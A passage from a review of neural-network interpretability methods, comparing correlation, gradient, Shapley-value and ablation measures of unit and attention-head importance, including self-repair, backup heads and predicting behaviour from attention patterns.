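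The two downstream measures are also related by their definitions. Output sensitivity is KᵀK, where K is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the hidden units. With ReLU, the outputs are locally linear in those units, so the loss curvature is KᵀCK, where C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. This would explain why much of their agreement was already present in 500 untrained networks. The upstream measures came to agree only through training, which also brought the two families slightly closer together.

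Covariance and output sensitivity can agree on how to group units. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues found most robust to weight noise, HHᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so the two measures would give the same groups if the activations average to zero. Ordinary training on digits evidently doesn't produce this match.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout increased the modularity score Q more than any other form of regularisation, although they had expected it to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many units. Q rose because dropout made units within a group behave almost like copies of each other. This kind of redundancy makes a unit's role hard to detect by ablating that unit alone. The researchers did not ablate any units, so their results only compare correlations with derivatives.

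### Activity and contribution

If several units can replace one another, we can measure each unit's contribution by removing units in many different combinations. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Shapley value from game theory. The method starts with all units removed, restores them one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A unit's Shapley value is the average change when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. In the network with y = max(h₁, h₂), a unit adds x if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored second, so each unit gets x/2.

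The researchers first applied the method to 30 sine waves feeding into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added up the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through tanh, the contributions no longer followed the waves in any simple way.

Recording an input's activity alone can't reveal its contribution to the output, because the contribution also depends on the other inputs. Suppose the output is tanh(a + b) and a is 1. If b is 0, a contributes tanh(1) = 0.76. If b is 3, a adds 0.76 when it is added first but only 0.004 when it is added after b, because the sum is then on the flat part of the curve. Its contribution is the average of the two, 0.38, even though its activity is the same as when b is 0.

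They then studied a small recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights, while the connections between the hidden units stay random. The network had learned to continue a chaotic signal. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large. Some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, while other units' contributions moved in the opposite direction or were uncorrelated with it.

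This network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activities, so we could also credit each unit with its activity times its output weight, which would track its activity perfectly. The Shapley values differ because removing a unit also changes the units it feeds. Some of the mismatch could come from the chaotic task, in which small changes grow over time, but Fakhar and colleagues also found a mismatch in a second network, which generated sine waves.

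### Finding attention heads by pattern or by effect

Researchers can likewise identify attention heads by where they attend or by how they affect the output. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two methods in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In-context learning here means learning a task, such as finding antonyms, from ten worked examples in the prompt.

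Induction heads are defined by their attention pattern. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. Yin and Steinhardt scored each head by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention the head paid to that following token.

Function-vector heads are defined by their effect. The researchers averaged a head's output over prompts for one task, patched this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

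In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads initially seemed to harm in-context learning more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

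*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had identified induction heads as the main source of in-context learning, but it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Which heads matter therefore depends partly on which behaviour researchers measure.

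The comparison slightly favours the causal score, because it comes from the same sort of task as the final test, while the induction score comes from random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents direct leakage but does not remove this advantage. They also found that many function-vector heads are induction heads early in training and later lose that pattern.

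### Later layers that compensate

Removing a head can do little damage even if the head directly contributes a lot to the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated, including the effect of changes in later layers.

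In one study, researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. It was smaller for most prompts and layers. After they ablated the attention in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers also lowered the predicted word's score less than before. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of such compensation.

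Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

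Up to about 30% of the compensation after a head is removed may come from the final normalisation step. Suppose a word has a score of 15, to which a head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the residual stream shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which might raise all scores by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has responded.

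Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a reaction to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then gradually changed these neurons' activations from the value on a true statement to the value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons.

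If later units switched on only after losing the signal, their contributions would stay flat and then rise. In 68 of the 81 later directions tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the direction was already counteracting the neurons before ablation removed them. The evidence comes mostly from one task, and the researchers had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood. The linear relationship also held only within the natural range of activations.

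Gradients differ greatly depending on whether compensation is an always-active offset or a backup that switches on. In both columns of the table, h₁ = h₂ = 5 and the output is y = h₁ + u, where u is a later unit.

| | Counterweight, u = −0.6h₁ | Backup, u = ReLU(h₂ − 1 − h₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 5 |
| Direct effect of h₁ | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times activation for h₁ | 2 | 5 |
| Fall in output after setting h₁ to zero | 2 | 1 |
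| Self-repair | 3 | 4 |

With a linear counterweight, the gradient and ablation agree, because the gradient already includes the path through u. Only the direct effect is misleading. With the backup, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change in h₁, but it doesn't account for the unit that switches on after a large one. Correlations are the same in either case, because recordings of the intact network don't show compensation that happens after an ablation.

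### Dormant backups

In the second column of the table, h₂ is hard to find. Imagine an unused unit h₃ that is also a copy of the input. Both h₂ and h₃ correlate perfectly with the output, have a gradient of zero and can be ablated without effect. But after we remove h₁, removing h₂ lowers the output from 4 to 0, while removing h₃ still does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such pairs exist, so even activations, derivatives and single ablations together can't always identify a backup. Patching sometimes can, since replacing h₂ with 8 would raise the output from 5 to 7.

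On the names task, three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output, but ablating all three changes the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Eight known backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring how much the effect of ablating a head grew once the main heads were removed. This measure ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 67% for the best gradient-based method on the intact model. A gradient-based method also reached 94% when they compared its results with and without the main heads. Both approaches require knowing the main heads in advance, and removing other sets of three heads that did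 similar damage did not reveal the backups.

Redundancy can also involve parts that look unimportant when removed individually. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied parts of list-sorting transformers that had large weight gradients but small ablation effects. Removing one such part reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together reduced it by 43.8. The networks had at least 3.5 such parts on average, so adding their individual effects predicts a loss of about 11 points or more. The joint loss is up to four times that, which is strong evidence of redundancy. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares removing several parts with removing one.

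Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found it in a vision model, where it depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Despite these problems, many researchers treat interventions as the only sound basis for explaining a network's behaviour. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) challenges this view. It found that attention patterns observed in small transformers can predict how the models will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

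In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both the rule that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the stricter rule that the brackets must also be properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on similar data, but they differed on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

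Some attention heads tracked where a string breaks the nesting rule, which is wherever more brackets have closed than opened so far. Models that had such a head on familiar strings usually followed the rule on unfamiliar ones. Researchers could also predict this behavior better from the heads' patterns and the training settings together than from the settings alone.

Li and colleagues then intervened by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attended to violations became worse at applying the nesting rule. A more common kind of head attended to violations only if the string also ended in one. Models with these heads became better at applying the rule after the intervention, even though the presence of such heads had predicted that a model would apply it.

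Testing the same ablation on familiar strings would not have reliably predicted its effects on unfamiliar ones either. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of just 0.24. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would use, but ablating the heads barely changed the model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

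This is good evidence that observation can forecast behaviour, but the correlation is across many trained models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs is known, while the others in this comparison are across inputs to one model. A researcher with a single large model doesn't have such a set of models to learn from. Attention patterns can also vary among networks that do the same task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found widely different patterns in transformers trained on bracket strings, even when only the random starting point differed.

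A researcher also can't tell from a forecast what to change. Removing the more common kind of head to stop a model from following the nesting rule would tend to make the model follow it more often.
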